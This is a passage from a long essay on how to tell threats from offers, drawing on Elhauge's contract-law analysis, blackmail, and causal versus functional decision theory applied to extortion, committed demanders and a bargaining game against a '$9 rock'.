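In the second row, if the law stopped the men from renegotiating, each would earn $90 instead of $100 and the company would lose its crew. The court did not question an earlier raise, which increased many of the men's fixed pay from $50 to $60 before they sailed. Elhauge infers that the market wage had risen and that the men would have refused to board without the raise.

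### The proof

Elhauge generalises this with three outcomes: the original contract (C), the modified contract (M) and the threatened action (T). A small t marks their value to the threatener, and a small r their value to the recipient. The recipient likes the original contract best and the threatened action least, so Cr > Mr > Tr. The threatener likes the modified contract best, or she would not have asked for it. That leaves two possible rankings for her:

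- Uncontrived warning: Mt > Tt > Ct.
- Contrived threat: Mt > Ct > Tt.

Suppose the law prevents her from making the threat, and so from getting the modification. If the warning was uncontrived, she takes the threatened action, because she prefers it to the contract. The recipient gets Tr instead of Mr and she gets Tt instead of Mt, so both are worse off. If the threat was contrived, she keeps to the contract. The recipient is better off, because he gets Cr instead of Mr, and she is worse off, because she gets Ct instead of Mt.

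Elhauge argues that even the threatener would have wanted contrived threats prohibited when she signed the original contract. A company that expects such threats will pay less and invest less in things like canneries. She also doesn't need a threat to get a change that benefits the two of them overall. If new terms are worth $60 more to her and $40 less to the other side, she can offer the other side $50 to accept them. When a contrived threat fails, either she carries it out and both lose, or she drops it after a pointless quarrel.

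This part of the argument requires an earlier agreement whose terms can reflect the risk of threats. Alice and Bob have no such agreement, so a prohibition would cost the responsive threatener her $1,000. But the argument about the recipient still applies to Bob, who is helped by blocking contrived threats and hurt by blocking uncontrived warnings.

Elhauge finds the same pattern in constitutional law. In 2012 the United States Supreme Court considered a law expanding Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Congress had threatened to take existing Medicaid money from any state that refused the expansion. Elhauge judges this threat contrived because Congress preferred the existing programme to no Medicaid at all, and would have kept funding it if it could not make the threat. But Congress offered the new money only to get the expansion, so its threat to withhold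 that money was uncontrived. The Court struck down the threat to existing funds and allowed the condition on new ones.

Courts can't observe what would have happened, so they look for an objective reason for the threatened action. In *Austin Instrument v. Loral* (1971), a supplier of gear parts threatened to stop deliveries unless its customer ordered all the parts for a second contract and paid more under the first. The supplier blamed rising costs. Elhauge finds this explanation implausible, because a firm that loses money on a part doesn't usually insist on supplying more of it, and the supplier also wanted a higher price for parts it had already delivered.

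Sometimes the harm might have happened anyway. In *Wolf v. Marlton* (1959), a divorcing couple wanted to get out of buying a house on a new estate. They threatened to complete the purchase and resell to someone chosen to lower the value of the developer's other plots. There was some chance that the highest bidder would have been such a person anyway. Elhauge counts a threat as contrived if it overstates those odds, and as an uncontrived warning if it reports them accurately. Suppose there was a 30% chance that Alice would have pressed the button without making a demand. If she says so honestly, Bob faces an expected loss of $3,000 and is still better off paying $1,000. If she says that she will certainly press it, she is adding the other 70 percentage points to get his money.

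### Credible but contrived

Contrived threats are often credible. To decide whether a threat is credible, we ask what the speaker would do after making it and meeting a refusal. To decide whether it is contrived, we ask what she would have done if she had never been able to make it. The online discussion *semi open thread blackmail* gives a case where the answers differ. A car dealer has to supply a car under a contract that doesn't specify the colour. Black paint costs him £1 and green costs £150. The buyer much prefers black, so the dealer binds himself to use green unless she pays another £10. His threat is credible because he has bound himself to carry it out, but it is also contrived, since he would have used black if he had been unable to demand the £10.

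Elhauge describes several ways in which making a threat can make the speaker more likely to act on it:

- She can carry it out in stages. Workers who withhold their labour one day at a time hurt the employer every day, and can expect him to give in before it has cost them much.
- She may want a reputation for keeping her word when she threatens people in future.
- She may lose face, or feel that she has, if she backs down.
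- She may have bound herself, or taken on debts so that a court could recover little from her if she broke the contract.

A small chance of harm can also be enough to make you comply. If someone holds a gun to your head and there is a 1% chance that they will fire, you will probably sign.

Elhauge criticises papers from 2004 and 2005 by the legal scholars Oren Bar-Gill and Omri Ben-Shahar. By his account, they want courts to enforce a contract change if the threat behind it was credible, or if the victim knew that it was not. Courts could refuse only when the victim had mistaken an empty threat for a credible one. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar use the victim's position after the threat as the baseline, treating the threat as an unfortunate part of the victim's situation.

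Enforcing the promise can help the victim. If the fishermen will certainly leave unless they get an enforceable promise of $100, a court that won't enforce it leaves the company with no way to keep them. Elhauge answers that the law should discourage such threats, and fishermen who know they can't collect the $100 have no reason to demand it. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar are considering a victim who already faces a threat, while Elhauge is choosing a rule that future threateners will know about. This is the same difference as the one between Bob's act and his policy.

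Elhauge also finds a circularity in the credibility test, which he says Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar acknowledge. Suppose that carrying out a threat pays only because it helps the threatener succeed with later threats. If courts enforce the resulting agreements, her threats are credible, and under the test courts should enforce the agreements. If courts refuse, her threats are not credible, and refusing is also consistent with the test. Courts therefore can't use the test to choose between the two practices. Elhauge's own test avoids the problem because nobody can build a reputation for carrying out threats in a world where no threats can be made. Even so, such a rule deters only threateners who pay attention to it.

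### Commitments made before the threat

Elhauge's and Schelling's tests give different answers when Alice prepares in advance. As Elhauge reads him, Schelling counts a statement as a warning if, just before making it, the speaker would have found it in her interest to take the action. Suppose that on Monday Alice signs an agreement with a friend to forfeit $2,000 if, by Wednesday, Bob has neither paid her nor lost his money. On Tuesday she sends her demand. If Bob refuses, pressing the button costs her $500 and not pressing it costs her $2,000. Pressing is now in her interest, so her demand is a warning on Schelling's test.

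Elhauge calls Alice's threat contrived because she would never have signed the agreement if she had been unable to ask Bob for money. He says the same of threats that people make believable by taking on debts or extra costs, or by working themselves into anger. One court has held that a party's reason for changing a contract must lie outside its own control. Elhauge reports that even Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar would make an exception to their test for deliberate efforts to make a threat believable.

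This may be slightly unfair to Schelling, who was explaining how threats work and drew no conclusions about which should be permitted. Since he described a threat as a commitment, he could also have treated Monday's agreement and Tuesday's message as parts of one threat. But Elhauge's version avoids having to choose a date for the predicted baseline. If Alice had been unable to make demands, there would have been no agreement on Monday and no danger on Tuesday.

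### Elhauge's objections to Nozick

Nozick's moral baseline changes the verdict only when the speaker would have done the wrongful thing anyway. Elhauge thinks it does harm in exactly those cases, because a slave-owner who can't propose to skip a beating in return for a task will carry on with the beating. Elhauge also objects that Nozick never defined what morality requires. If breaking a contract is always wrong, even the fishermen with a $90 offer are making an impermissible threat.

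A defender of the moral baseline can reply that even if the proposal is a threat, the slave can accept it, do the task and still have a claim against his owner afterwards. The label matters so much to Elhauge because, in contract law, it decides whether the agreement stands. He also sets aside threats of unlawful action at the start, because the law can condemn them without his test. Alice's button would presumably fall into that group, so applying the test to her goes beyond the cases he designed it for.

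Another objection is to a baseline Nozick sometimes uses, which is what the victim expected before he heard the threat. Nearly everyone expects the other side to keep a contract, so nearly every announcement of a breach would count as a threat, even when the breach was coming anyway. A defender of the predicted baseline can accept this objection, because it applies to only one version of that baseline.

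Nozick would also count a contrived threat as an offer if the recipient ended up better off than predicted. Elhauge replies that a recipient who really preferred the new terms would have accepted them without a threat, and that the choice should be the recipient's. A defender of the moral baseline has little reason to disagree.

The last dispute is whether the distinction between threats and offers has to be normative. Nozick thought so, while Elhauge says his own distinction is purely factual. The defender can use Elhauge's examples against him. In 1849 three whaling ships found a fourth stranded in the Arctic just before winter and bought its oil at a very low price. The Supreme Court refused to enforce the sale. Elhauge calls the buyers' threat to leave the oil behind contrived, because they would gladly have taken it at the rate salvage law sets when there is no contract. But he admits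 this depends on having a "known, desirable price baseline", which requires someone to judge which price is desirable.

The test can also favour people with worse characters. The passer-by who will rescue a drowning man only for $10,000 is making a contrived threat if he would otherwise have jumped in for nothing, but a warning with an offer attached if he would otherwise have watched the man drown. This distinction makes sense for discouraging threats, because a firm refusal to pay would lead the decent passer-by to attempt the rescue anyway, but not the callous one, though it seems backwards as a judgement of how each behaved.

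In other cases the test improves on the predicted baseline. The public pharmacist who has always demanded bribes would presumably dispense the medicine if he couldn't ask for a bribe, so his threat is contrived no matter how long he has been making it. The butcher who raises his prices isn't threatening anyone, because if he couldn't charge this customer the new price, he would sell the meat to somebody else who would pay it. Elhauge says this holds even for a monopolist.

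### Blackmail and the photographer

Revealing an affair is often lawful, and so is asking for money, but demanding money by threatening to reveal an affair is blackmail. *Coercion, Threats, and the Puzzle of Blackmail* argues that this is puzzling because the law rarely considers motives, and motives are what matter in these cases. Elhauge instead asks whether the blackmailer would have revealed the secret if he couldn't have sold his silence.

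A blackmailer who couldn't make a threat usually wouldn't publish the secret, because collecting convincing evidence takes effort and publishing it risks a libel suit. If the law prevents a contrived threat of this kind, the victim keeps both his money and his secret, and the public learns no less than if he had paid. But if an investigative reporter who was going to publish anyway takes money to drop the story, she and her subject both prefer that to publication, while her readers lose the story. Elhauge thinks the law should refuse to enforce such agreements when they conceal crimes, because of the harm to the public. When the secret is merely embarrassing, he finds it less clear whose interests should prevail.

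Armstrong's photographer, who sells an adulterous couple pictures of themselves, seemed to be a blackmailer if he had followed them and perhaps not if they had wandered into his shot. On Elhauge's test, what matters is what he would have done with the picture:

| | He would have published it anyway | He would not have published it |
|---|---|---|
| Took it by chance | Uncontrived: it belongs in his exhibition of street scenes | Contrived: he would have left it in a drawer |
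| Took it by design | Uncontrived: a newspaper had commissioned it | Contrived: he followed the couple to have something to sell them |

How he got the picture is still useful evidence. If he followed the couple for weeks with no other buyer in mind, he probably had no plan to publish.

Armstrong's photographer who works near popular meeting places is harder to classify. Suppose most couples pay him, and he sells pictures of the others to a gossip site for $50 each. If he had said nothing to a particular couple, he would have sold their picture to the site, so his demand looks like a warning. But if he had never been able to ask couples for money, he would have gone out of business there and never taken the picture, so on that reading the threat is contrived.

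### What exactly to take away

The photographer case shows that "if no threat could be made" can mean several things. It could mean that Alice stays silent this once, that she can't communicate demands and always knew she couldn't, that she can't commit herself to pressing the button, or that she doesn't believe Bob responds to incentives.

| What we take away | Case 1: responsive threatener | Case 2: unconditional committer | Case 3: independent harm |
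|---|---|---|---|
| The message | Bob keeps his money | Depends on how she built the machine | Alice destroys it |
| The power to communicate | Bob keeps his money | Bob keeps his money | Alice destroys it |
| The power to commit | Bob keeps his money | Bob keeps his money | Alice destroys it |
| The belief that Bob responds to incentives | Bob keeps his money | Alice destroys it | Alice destroys it |

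Elhauge usually asks what the speaker would have done if she had been unable to communicate a threat. By this test, the responsive threatener and the unconditional committer are both making contrived threats. The committer built her machine to collect money, and if she couldn't demand any, the machine would only lose her $500. The payoffs also fit his proof, since in both cases Alice ranks payment ($1,000) above leaving Bob alone ($0), and leaving him alone above pressing the button (−$500).

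When the harm is independent, she prefers pressing the button ($800) to leaving him alone, so she is giving an uncontrived warning and offering to spare his money for $1,000. Not everyone would accept this verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* reports that Michael Gorr would find it coercive if Smith, whose television-watching Jones severely disapproves of, offered to give it up for a fee. Smith was going to watch television anyway, so on Elhauge's test he is only selling a favour.

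The size of a demand can also make it contrived. Elhauge discusses a supplier of metal castings who demands 75 cents each instead of the agreed 50, when rivals facing the same costs charge 55. He thinks a demand for 55 cents could be an uncontrived warning, but a demand for 75 is contrived because a smaller rise would have been enough. By the same reasoning, part of Alice's $1,000 demand is contrived, because she would have accepted anything over $800. So is part of the $100 that the fishermen asked for when they had an offer of $90.

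Elhauge concedes, however, that his test doesn't help when two parties are dividing a gain and no market price exists. A seller who holds out for more than his minimum and a buyer who holds out for less than her maximum are both making contrived threats. Bob would pay up to $10,000 to keep his savings, and the test doesn't determine where between $800 and $10,000 the price should fall.

Taking away Alice's power to commit also makes her offer worthless to Bob in this case, because once she has his $1,000, she can still earn another $800 by pressing the button. Bob needs her to be able to bind herself not to press it, even though the same power endangers him when she is a responsive threatener.

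We also have to say what else the speaker could have done. A robber who couldn't threaten people might knock them down and take their wallets. If so, the violence would have happened without any threat, and "your money or your life" counts as an uncontrived warning. A target who uses Elhauge's test as a general guide can't leave this case to the criminal law, as Elhauge can.

Of the three, only the unconditional committer's classification depends on what we take away. By definition, she would go ahead even if she knew that Bob would refuse, so taking away her belief that he responds to incentives doesn't save his money. Yet that belief is the only one of the four things that Bob's policy can affect. He can become known as someone who never pays, but he can't remove her power to send demands or build machines. Similarly, a court that refuses to enforce agreements leaves people free to make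 threats and only takes away what they hoped to gain.

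## Demands that would come whatever the target's policy

Once Bob has read Alice's demand, being left alone is no longer a possible outcome. Vladimir Nesov, who opened an online discussion of what decision theorists mean by "blackmail", doubted for this reason that the word describes a feature of a decision problem. He asked why the default of being left alone should matter after a demand has arrived, since we then know that the default didn't happen. The remaining payoffs don't separate blackmail from trade either, because refraining from harm looks the same as doing good, so not blowing up someone's car would count as a charitable gift.

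His hypothesis was that "blackmail" is what it feels like when your mind has already concluded, by a process you can't inspect, that you shouldn't cooperate. If so, "don't give in to blackmail" is nearly empty advice, because it only means that Bob should refuse the demands he ought to refuse, and he still has to identify them by intuition.

One participant replied that the default matters because the blackmailer could have chosen it. Nesov asked why we should compare the demand with that default rather than with some other event that didn't happen, such as the Flying Spaghetti Monster giving the target $1,000. The participant answered that a convincing commitment to refuse would have kept the blackmailer away, but that the monster wouldn't have appeared whatever the target committed to. A target wants to be the person a trader chooses, but not the person a threatener chooses.

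Nesov later guessed that you are being blackmailed when the right course is to make your own situation as unlikely as possible by accepting a loss when it arises. Armstrong objected that this describes the blackmailer equally well. Someone who threatens a nuclear war that would kill both sides also commits himself to a terrible outcome in order to make it unlikely.

### The policy test

A commenter on Armstrong's *Extortion and trade negotiations* turned the idea about commitment into a definition, the policy test. Under this test, a demand is extortion if the target does better by being known to refuse it, and trade if the target does better by being known to accept it. Buying bread counts as trade because a customer known to refuse every price would get no bread.

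The commenter wanted to stop talking about defaults because the word makes people think of norms, which seemed the wrong place to start. Somebody replied that this only renames the default. That is partly right, because the test still compares two outcomes. But both outcomes follow from policies that Bob could adopt, so he needs to know how Alice would treat someone known to refuse, rather than what is normal or what she owes him. That may be just as hard to find out.

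The test is also clearer than a suggestion made in Nesov's discussion, because "known to refuse" describes a definite sort of person. The suggestion was to ask what the demander would do if she didn't think the target responded to incentives. Another participant asked what such a target would respond to instead, perhaps a random number generator.

However, the price can make a demand count as extortion even when the harm is independent. In that case, Alice would accept any price above $800. If she knew that Bob would pay $850 but never $1,000, she would ask for $850, and he would save $150. Bob therefore does better if he is known to refuse $1,000, so her demand for that amount counts as extortion. By the same argument, any price above a seller's minimum is extortion if the seller would lower it for a customer known to be stubborn. To avoid this result, we have to hold the price fixed and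 compare paying it with getting no deal, as we do in the verdicts below.

Another difficulty is that the test favors the target, whoever the target is. Participants in a further discussion of extortion applied a closely related test to some awkward cases. In one, a police negotiator tells a kidnapper that he will die if he kills his hostage. Under the related test, the negotiator is an extortionist, because the kidnapper would have done better to arrange beforehand for the hostage to die automatically unless he got his money. A woman who will scratch and shout if anyone grabs her purse is also an extortionist under this test, because a thief could do better if she knew that scratching and shouting would never stop him.

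One participant compared her with a child who throws a tantrum until his parents buy him a toy. The child has no right to the toy, whereas the woman is making trouble to keep what is hers. That distinction is sensible, but it relies on the moral baseline again. Armstrong notes that many boycotts in the American civil rights movement could count as extortion, depending on the default. Under the policy test, a boycott is extortion, however just its cause, if nobody would have organised it against a company known never to yield.

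These examples show that we can't use the policy test to decide who is in the wrong, but they are no objection to Bob using it to work out which demands he can discourage.

### With the demand in hand

A reputation for refusing requires Bob to refuse when a demand comes, and philosophers disagree about whether that could be rational. Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act with the best expected consequences. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, proposed a rival theory in which a decision is the output of a fixed procedure and the agent should choose the output that would lead to the best outcome. If somebody has accurately predicted that output, a different output would have meant a different prediction, and the theory requires the agent to take that into account.

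In their own blackmail case, a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. She receives the letter. Under evidential decision theory, she should choose the act that would be the best news. That act is paying, because it would mean that she has no termites.

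She should refuse under both causal and functional decision theory. A causal theorist reasons that the house already has termites or doesn't, so paying the $1,000 can't change that. A functional theorist also accepts this, but adds that a policy of paying would have changed when the letter came. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an infestation. A known payer gets the letter in the 90% of cases where the house is sound, and loses $900 on average. A known refuser gets it only when she has termites, and never pays. The letter is therefore extortion on the policy test, even though its sender does nothing to the house and threatens nothing. It would be hard to call the letter a threat on any of the baselines.

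Causal and functional decision theory differ on ordinary blackmail because paying prevents the harm. Once Bob has received a demand from the responsive threatener, he should pay under causal decision theory. Under functional decision theory he should refuse, because she predicts his behavior well and would not have threatened someone who would refuse.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and later published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines that you have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it came out, and that you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. He thinks you should obviously pay. Refusers may seldom receive such demands, but you have received one, and in his words, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He stipulates that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible,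 so a refuser could end up in this position. You are also certain never to face anything similar again, so refusing can't protect you in future.

A reader called artifax replied that if the blackmailer never errs, it is logically impossible for someone who would refuse to receive a demand, so we learn nothing by asking how badly that person would do. Artifax added that if the blackmailer sometimes errs, people who would refuse are still blackmailed less often than they are spared. Schwarz pointed out that he had assumed a blackmailer who could err. He agreed that selfish agents who follow functional decision theory often do better on average, but he would judge a theory instead by its results in the decision problems people face, however they came to face them.

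In another reply, a user called dxu argued that the blackmailer decides what to do by working out how you would react. The "you" considering the demand may therefore be only a hypothetical version of yourself, and your decision helps determine whether it is. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. He also conceded early on that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises, which seems right.

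The $1 price makes his example more persuasive, and it also affects which policy is better. Suppose ruin costs $10,000. A known payer loses $1 to every blackmailer, while a known refuser loses $10,000 whenever one goes ahead anyway. Refusing is the better policy only if blackmailers misread refusers less than one time in 10,000. An "extremely reliable" blackmailer might not be that accurate, in which case someone who thinks only about policies should also pay the $1.

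Bob may be able to refuse without settling the dispute. Schwarz suggests that an agent with enough pride would rather bring the blackmailer down with him than submit, and for that agent refusing is rational even on causal decision theory. Bob could also bind himself before any demand arrives. Schwarz later discusses agents who bind themselves to a choice that someone will predict, and says that when the time comes they carry out the plan blindly without deciding anything. If Bob had bound himself in this way, he would refuse, but Schwarz could still maintain that no rational person would choose to refuse at that point.

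The unconditional committer raises no such dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish things that depend on a prediction of your decision from things that are merely correlated with it. In their example, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both lung cancer and a love of smoking. Someone who enjoys smoking may as well smoke, because the lesion doesn't model her and her decision can't affect it. The committer didn't model Bob before she built her machine, so she is like the lesion in this respect. Functional decision theory therefore tells Bob to pay her, as causal decision theory does.

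### The three cases on every test

Only the responsive threatener's demand is a threat under the policy test. Being known to refuse saves Bob $1,000 when he faces her, but costs him $9,000 in each of the other two cases.

The table compares these verdicts with those of the earlier tests, on the assumptions that Alice has no right to destroy Bob's money and that in Armstrong's default she leaves it alone.

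| | Case 1: responsive threatener | Case 2: unconditional committer | Case 3: independent harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted baseline | Threat | Threat before the commitment, offer after it | Offer |
| Moral baseline | Threat | Threat | Threat |
| Nozick's preference rule | Threat | Threat | Threat |
| Frankfurt's subtraction | Threat | Threat | Threat |
| Stevens's test | Threat | Depends on how she built the machine | Offer |
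| Armstrong's conditions | Threat | Threat | Not a threat |
| Elhauge's no-threat baseline | Threat | Threat | Warning with an offer |
| Policy test | Threat | Not a threat | Not a threat |

All of the tests give the same result for the responsive threatener, so a target who met only responsive threateners could use any of them. The tests give different results for independent harm, depending on whether they take into account what Alice wanted for her own reasons.

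The unconditional committer is making a threat on the moral and no-threat baselines but not on the policy test. The predicted baseline and Stevens's test can also class her demand with independent harm, depending on when we make the prediction or how she built the machine. The policy test is the only one that does so on the grounds that she would treat a refuser no better than a payer.

A target whose rule is "refuse threats" will therefore lose $10,000 to the committer if he uses the moral or the no-threat baseline, and $1,000 if he uses the policy test. This favours the policy test only if only the money matters, which some people would dispute.

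### The committer and the cliff

A participant in another discussion explained why someone who refuses all threats can consistently carry an umbrella. People make threats because they expect you to change your behaviour in response, while rain falls whether or not you would respond with an umbrella. By that standard, the committer's machine is not a threat, and paying her is a precaution, like paying for the retaining wall under the crumbling cliff. Even the commenter who proposed the policy test wanted the option of paying someone who was going to hit him anyway to hit less hard.

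Negotiators sometimes encourage this comparison by presenting the harm as a hazard and themselves as people who can help you contain it. Armstrong describes some who say that they personally would accept your terms but can't be sure of controlling their army once it arrives, or that their president is crazy and needs a concession. These claims may be true, in which case a concession could be worth making.

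But Alice, unlike a cliff, created the danger and profits from it. Bob's $1,000 may pay for another machine, or show other people that such machines are profitable. If so, refusing does deter later demands, though not the one Bob has received. This is why Baumann thought governments shouldn't pay ransom, and *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* likewise argues that a single target facing many possible extorters has a reason to resist even at great loss to itself.

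An individual target has less influence over whether the demand comes than the targets have as a group. Suppose Alice sends machines to a thousand households, including Bob's, without asking who will pay. Each machine earns her $1,000 if the owner pays and costs her $500 if he refuses, so she makes a profit as long as more than a third of them pay. Bob's refusal changes that share by only a tenth of a percentage point. But if Alice knew that more than two thirds of the households would refuse, she would have no reason to send the machines. She is therefore a responsive threatener towards the households as a group, even though she is unconditional towards Bob.

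A law can change everybody's policy at once. The Volokh Conspiracy, an American law blog, reports that some countries outlaw ransom payments for this reason, and that the director of the FBI has urged companies not to pay ransomware hackers. Under functional decision theory, an agent in Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the prisoner's dilemma should cooperate with a twin who reasons exactly as she does, because the twin will reach the same conclusion. Bob could likewise treat all the other households' refusals as following from his own decision if they reasoned exactly as he does, but real neighbours are seldom that similar.

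The remaining objection is that Alice wrongs Bob, which a cliff can't do. This matters afterwards, because Bob may fairly ask for his money back and the police have a reason to arrest her, even if she would have made the demand whatever his reputation. It gives him less reason to refuse, because if he does, Alice commits a worse wrong by destroying $10,000 instead of taking $1,000. Bob might still refuse because he can't bear to let her profit, but he would have to care about that more than about the $9,000 difference.

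Bob therefore seems right to treat a demand that really is unconditional as he would a hazard, provided that paying doesn't encourage many more demands. But the comparison is a poor guide to what Alice deserves or what the law should allow.

### How many committers make refusal too expensive

Bob usually won't know which kind of Alice he is dealing with, and may have to choose one policy for all of them. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, discusses a similar problem in bargaining between advanced AI systems. Some agents may already have committed to high demands, so insisting on fair terms with everyone is risky. The size of the risk depends on how common such agents are.

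Let q be the fraction of possible demanders who are unconditional committers, and suppose that all the others are responsive threateners who predict Bob perfectly. If he is known to pay, he loses $1,000 to either kind. If he is known to refuse, the responsive threateners leave him alone and the committers destroy his $10,000, so his expected loss is $10,000 × q. Refusing is the better policy when

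10,000q < 1,000, or q < 0.1.

Suppose the demand is for $1,000 and the threatened harm is $10,000. If 5% of possible demanders are committers, a target who refuses loses $500 on average, while one who pays loses $1,000. If 20% are committers, refusing loses $2,000 on average. Refusal is better as long as the share of committers is smaller than the demand divided by the harm. With the same harm, the break-even share is 50% for a demand of $5,000 but only 1% for a demand of $100. A small demand backed by a large harm is therefore hard to refuse as a matter of policy, even if nearly everyone who makes such demands is only pretending to be unconditionally committed.

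The calculation assumes that Bob cares equally about every dollar, although losing all his money might be more than ten times as bad for him as losing a tenth of it. It also assumes that paying always prevents the harm, that everyone demands the same amount, and that Bob can't tell the two kinds of demander apart. If he could, he would refuse the responsive threateners and pay the committers. Anyone with an independent reason to destroy his money also counts toward q, because she too would destroy it if he refused to pay.

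The assumption of perfect prediction matters a lot. Suppose responsive threateners mistake a refuser for a payer with probability e, and press the button when he refuses. The refuser's expected loss is then $10,000 × (q + (1 − q)e). If e is 5%, refusing is better only if q is below about 5.3%.

The calculation is also biased against refusal because it gives Bob one possible demander whatever his policy, when a known payer may attract more. If his reputation for paying brought him four extra responsive threateners, each taking $1,000, paying would cost him $5,000 in total. None of those four would have threatened him if he were known to refuse, so refusal would be the better policy as long as the chance that the original demander was a committer was below 50%.

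Nobody seems to have measured q for any real population of demanders. The Volokh Conspiracy says that kidnappers and ransomware hackers are likely to be sophisticated planners, and that expecting payment may encourage them. This suggests that few would persist if they knew nobody paid. But they might still target a single victim who refuses to pay, because a hacker could plan around the average victim and send everyone the same demand. So q may be low for a government setting policy for a whole country but high for a single company.

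If Bob is known to refuse demands and receives one from someone who predicts him perfectly, she must be an unconditional committer or have an independent reason to harm him. If her predictions are imperfect, she may also have wrongly expected him to give in. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 possible demanders are unconditional committers and the rest are responsive threateners, who wrongly expect a refuser to give in 2% of the time. Bob then receives demands from all 50 committers and 19 of the 950 responsive threateners, so about 72% of the demands come from committers.

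To pay committers without attracting a responsive threatener, Bob needs evidence that a demand is unconditional beyond the fact that it has come. Once a demand has come, it is probably unconditional, and paying would save him $9,000 whether it is or not. But if he pays every demand for that reason, he isn't a refuser, and a responsive threatener who understood him would expect him to pay and would make her demand.

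The calculation also treats q as fixed. But a threatener can commit herself just as a target can, as in Baumann's example of two agents who read each other's source code. DiGiovanni and a commenter on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* make a similar point. If enough otherwise responsive threateners commit themselves, q rises above 0.1 and refusing everyone becomes the worse policy.

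## Commitments made in order to look unconditional

Suppose Bob refuses responsive threateners and pays anyone whose demand doesn't depend on his policy. Once people know this, every responsive threatener has a reason to stop being responsive. If Alice stays responsive, she gets nothing from him. But if she builds a machine on Monday that she can't switch off, and on Tuesday it sends Bob a demand for $1,000, he sees that he can't influence the machine, so he pays.

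Like the machines she sent to a thousand households, this one is worth building if she thinks the chance of payment is more than one in three. By Tuesday, she is in the same position as an unconditional committer who built the same machine without considering how targets treat people with machines.

In Nesov's discussion of blackmail, a participant called MBlume argued that if Bob pays whenever a demand looks like an offer, people who deal with him have an incentive to make themselves sadistic so that their threats look like offers. Suppose Alice takes a pill that makes Bob's ruin worth $1,300 to her. Pressing the button still costs her $500, so she would now make a net gain of $800 by pressing it, as in the case of independent harm. Her demand is no longer a threat under Armstrong's conditions or Stevens's test, because both use her current preferences.

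The pill has drawbacks for Alice. She will no longer accept less than $800, and if Bob refuses she will gladly destroy his money, which she would have considered a waste of $500 before taking the pill. She took it because she expected Bob to pay. MBlume made the same point: people would not have changed themselves in this way unless they thought their target responded to incentives. The remark ends with "etc. etc.", which is reasonable because Alice can adapt to this reasoning as well.

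Both disguises suggest looking at how a commitment came about. Under what we can call the origin test, a demand is a threat if someone made the commitment behind it expecting targets to give in. Elhauge also condemns such commitments as contrived, but he asks what Alice would have done if she couldn't make demands, whereas under the origin test we ask what she would have done if she had expected targets to refuse. The origin test is the policy test applied to targets in general and to Alice's decision on Monday whether to build the machine.

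### Natural and manufactured boulders

Mikhail Samin uses "stone" to mean a player with fixed behaviour in a game whose payoffs everyone knows. He thinks agents who follow logical decision theory, the family of theories that includes functional decision theory, should treat a stone with "Threat" written on it like any other player who threatens them, even if its behaviour plainly doesn't depend on theirs. If they respond to its actions and ignore its internals, he argues, people will throw fewer stones at them.

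A commenter objected that a driver will swerve to avoid a boulder rolling towards the car, or a charging animal too stupid to model anybody's reasoning. If that is right, agents have an incentive to seem as unresponsive as boulders, or to avoid modelling others in any detail.

Samin replied that you should swerve as long as swerving doesn't send more boulders your way. You should therefore swerve for a boulder loosened by rain, which rolls whether or not drivers swerve, but not for one that someone made because he expected people to swerve. Samin counts the second boulder as a threat even if its maker wasn't thinking of you, as long as he expected some of all possible agents to give way. Samin applies the same idea to rent. A tenant should pay because the landlord would otherwise evict him to get rent from someone else, provided that nobody has reshaped the landlord's preferences to make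 this true.

Taken literally, the advice and the reply conflict. Two boulders of the same size on the same slope behave the same way and have the same internals, yet Samin would swerve for one and not for the other. The advice and the reply are consistent if the advice applies only once you know that someone is threatening you. The reply alone then defines a threat, by the boulder's history, and the advice adds that the boulder's inability to back down is no reason to give in. We also can't ignore everyone's internals, because whether a man pushed a boulder to make drivers swerve depends on what he was thinking when he pushed it.

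This standard changes the verdict on many unconditional committers. If Alice built her machine because she knew that most people pay, her demand is a threat under the origin test but not under Bob's policy test. She would count as a natural boulder only if she would have built the machine even knowing that nobody anywhere would pay. The machine would then only lose her money, so it is hard to see why she would build it unless she was confused or following a rule she had never examined.

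The origin test is therefore more demanding for Bob. If he follows it, he loses $10,000 to a machine that his own reputation could not have prevented, for the sake of a deterrent that works only if other targets refuse too.

### The rock that always claims $9

The online essay *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* tests logical decision theory with a small bargaining game. Two players each name a whole number of dollars, at least $1. If the numbers add up to $10 or less, each player gets the amount they named. Otherwise both get nothing. One possible player is a rock with "$9" painted on it.

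Against a logical decision theorist who knows what kind of player it faces, the rock does better than a logical or causal decision theorist would. The opponent's best reply to the rock is $1, so the rock gets $9. Another logical decision theorist can't average more than $5, because the two players have the same prospects and share at most $10. Against a causal decision theorist, the opponent names $9 and leaves the other player $1.

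You might therefore decide to become a rock, by binding yourself to name $9 or by building a robot that always does. According to the essay, this fails, because the opponent will name more than $1 and you will both get nothing. If the opponent yielded to every rock, players would turn themselves into rocks, and its usual $5 would fall to $1. By yielding only to natural rocks, it gives nobody a reason to become one. It also loses nothing by yielding to the natural ones, since there would be just as many of them if it didn't. (The opponent could even yield to manufactured rocks some of the time, as long as their makers averaged slightly less than $5.)

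How well a manufactured rock does depends on the opponent. A causal decision theorist who met one would name $1, because $1 is better than nothing and the rock's history doesn't affect what he can get from it now.

The essay then argues that no agent is rational in every problem, if being rational means winning at least as much as any other agent would have won in your place. It considers what any given agent X does against a natural $9 rock.

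- If X always names $1, consider the problem of playing against X. When X plays a copy of itself, it averages at most $5. The rock would get $9 from X, so the rock does better in that problem.
- If X sometimes names more than $1, consider the problem of playing against the rock. X gets nothing on those occasions and averages less than $1. A rock that always claims $1 would get $1 every time, so it does better in that problem.

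The average winnings are as follows:

| | Against a logical decision theorist who yields to natural rocks | Against a natural $9 rock |
|---|---|---|
| Natural $9 rock | $9 | $0 |
| Logical decision theorist | At most $5 | $1 |
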